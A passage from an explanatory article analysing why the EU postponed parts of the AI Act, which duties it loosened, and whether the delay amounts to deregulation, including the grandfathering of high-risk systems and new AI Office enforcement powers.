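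Other changes loosened existing duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough; they must only "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy. Machinery moved out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for convenience or to improve performance, unless its failure would endanger people.

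### Why the EU postponed the rules

The official explanation is that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which made compliance harder and more expensive than legislators had expected. There is good evidence for this. Zenner's account suggests that people foresaw the problem before the Act became law, and Sweden, Poland and Denmark gave the same reason. But the national governments that voted to give everyone more time were themselves responsible for the late authorities. If the civil society groups are right about the standards bodies, industry also helped cause the delay it cited.

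Company lobbying mattered, since industry associations were present when Poland collected its ideas. But it did not decide everything, because the companies failed to get a delay for general-purpose models.

That failure is also evidence against American pressure as the main cause. Biometric Update quotes an IAPP commentary that mentioned "direct requests from the U.S. government" and reports that Washington had asked Brussels to stop enforcing the law. American companies make many of the leading general-purpose models, so a delay meant to please Washington would probably have covered those models. American pressure may still have made Brussels more willing to reopen the law.

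Draghi's competitiveness agenda explains why the EU was receptive to all these complaints, but not why it postponed these particular rules or chose these dates. Macron's pledge was part of the same agenda. If the pledge had led to the postponement, France would probably have led the campaign for it, but Sweden, Poland, Czechia, Denmark and Germany all publicly supported a delay before France did. French officials may have pressed for a delay earlier in private.

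### Is a delay deregulation?

The critics' best evidence is what happened to the sustainability rules. The EU delayed them in April 2025, and in February 2026 it restricted the reporting duties to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. The company chiefs had asked for the same sequence of delay and then cuts for the AI Act.

Defenders of the delay reply that it leaves the high-risk duties in place. Companies will still have to assess risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight, but later. The IAPP commentary, which opposed giving in to Washington, accepted that companies might need a few more months and said this was "not the same as deregulation". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, also found a delay acceptable, but warned that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long, according to IAPP's *European Commission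 holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

For some systems, though, the delay could be a lasting exemption. The Act has always exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules applied, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the date lets more systems qualify. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

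The law therefore combined postponement with deregulation, but it also strengthened enforcement. It gave the Commission's AI Office the power to inspect companies and fine them over certain AI systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group.
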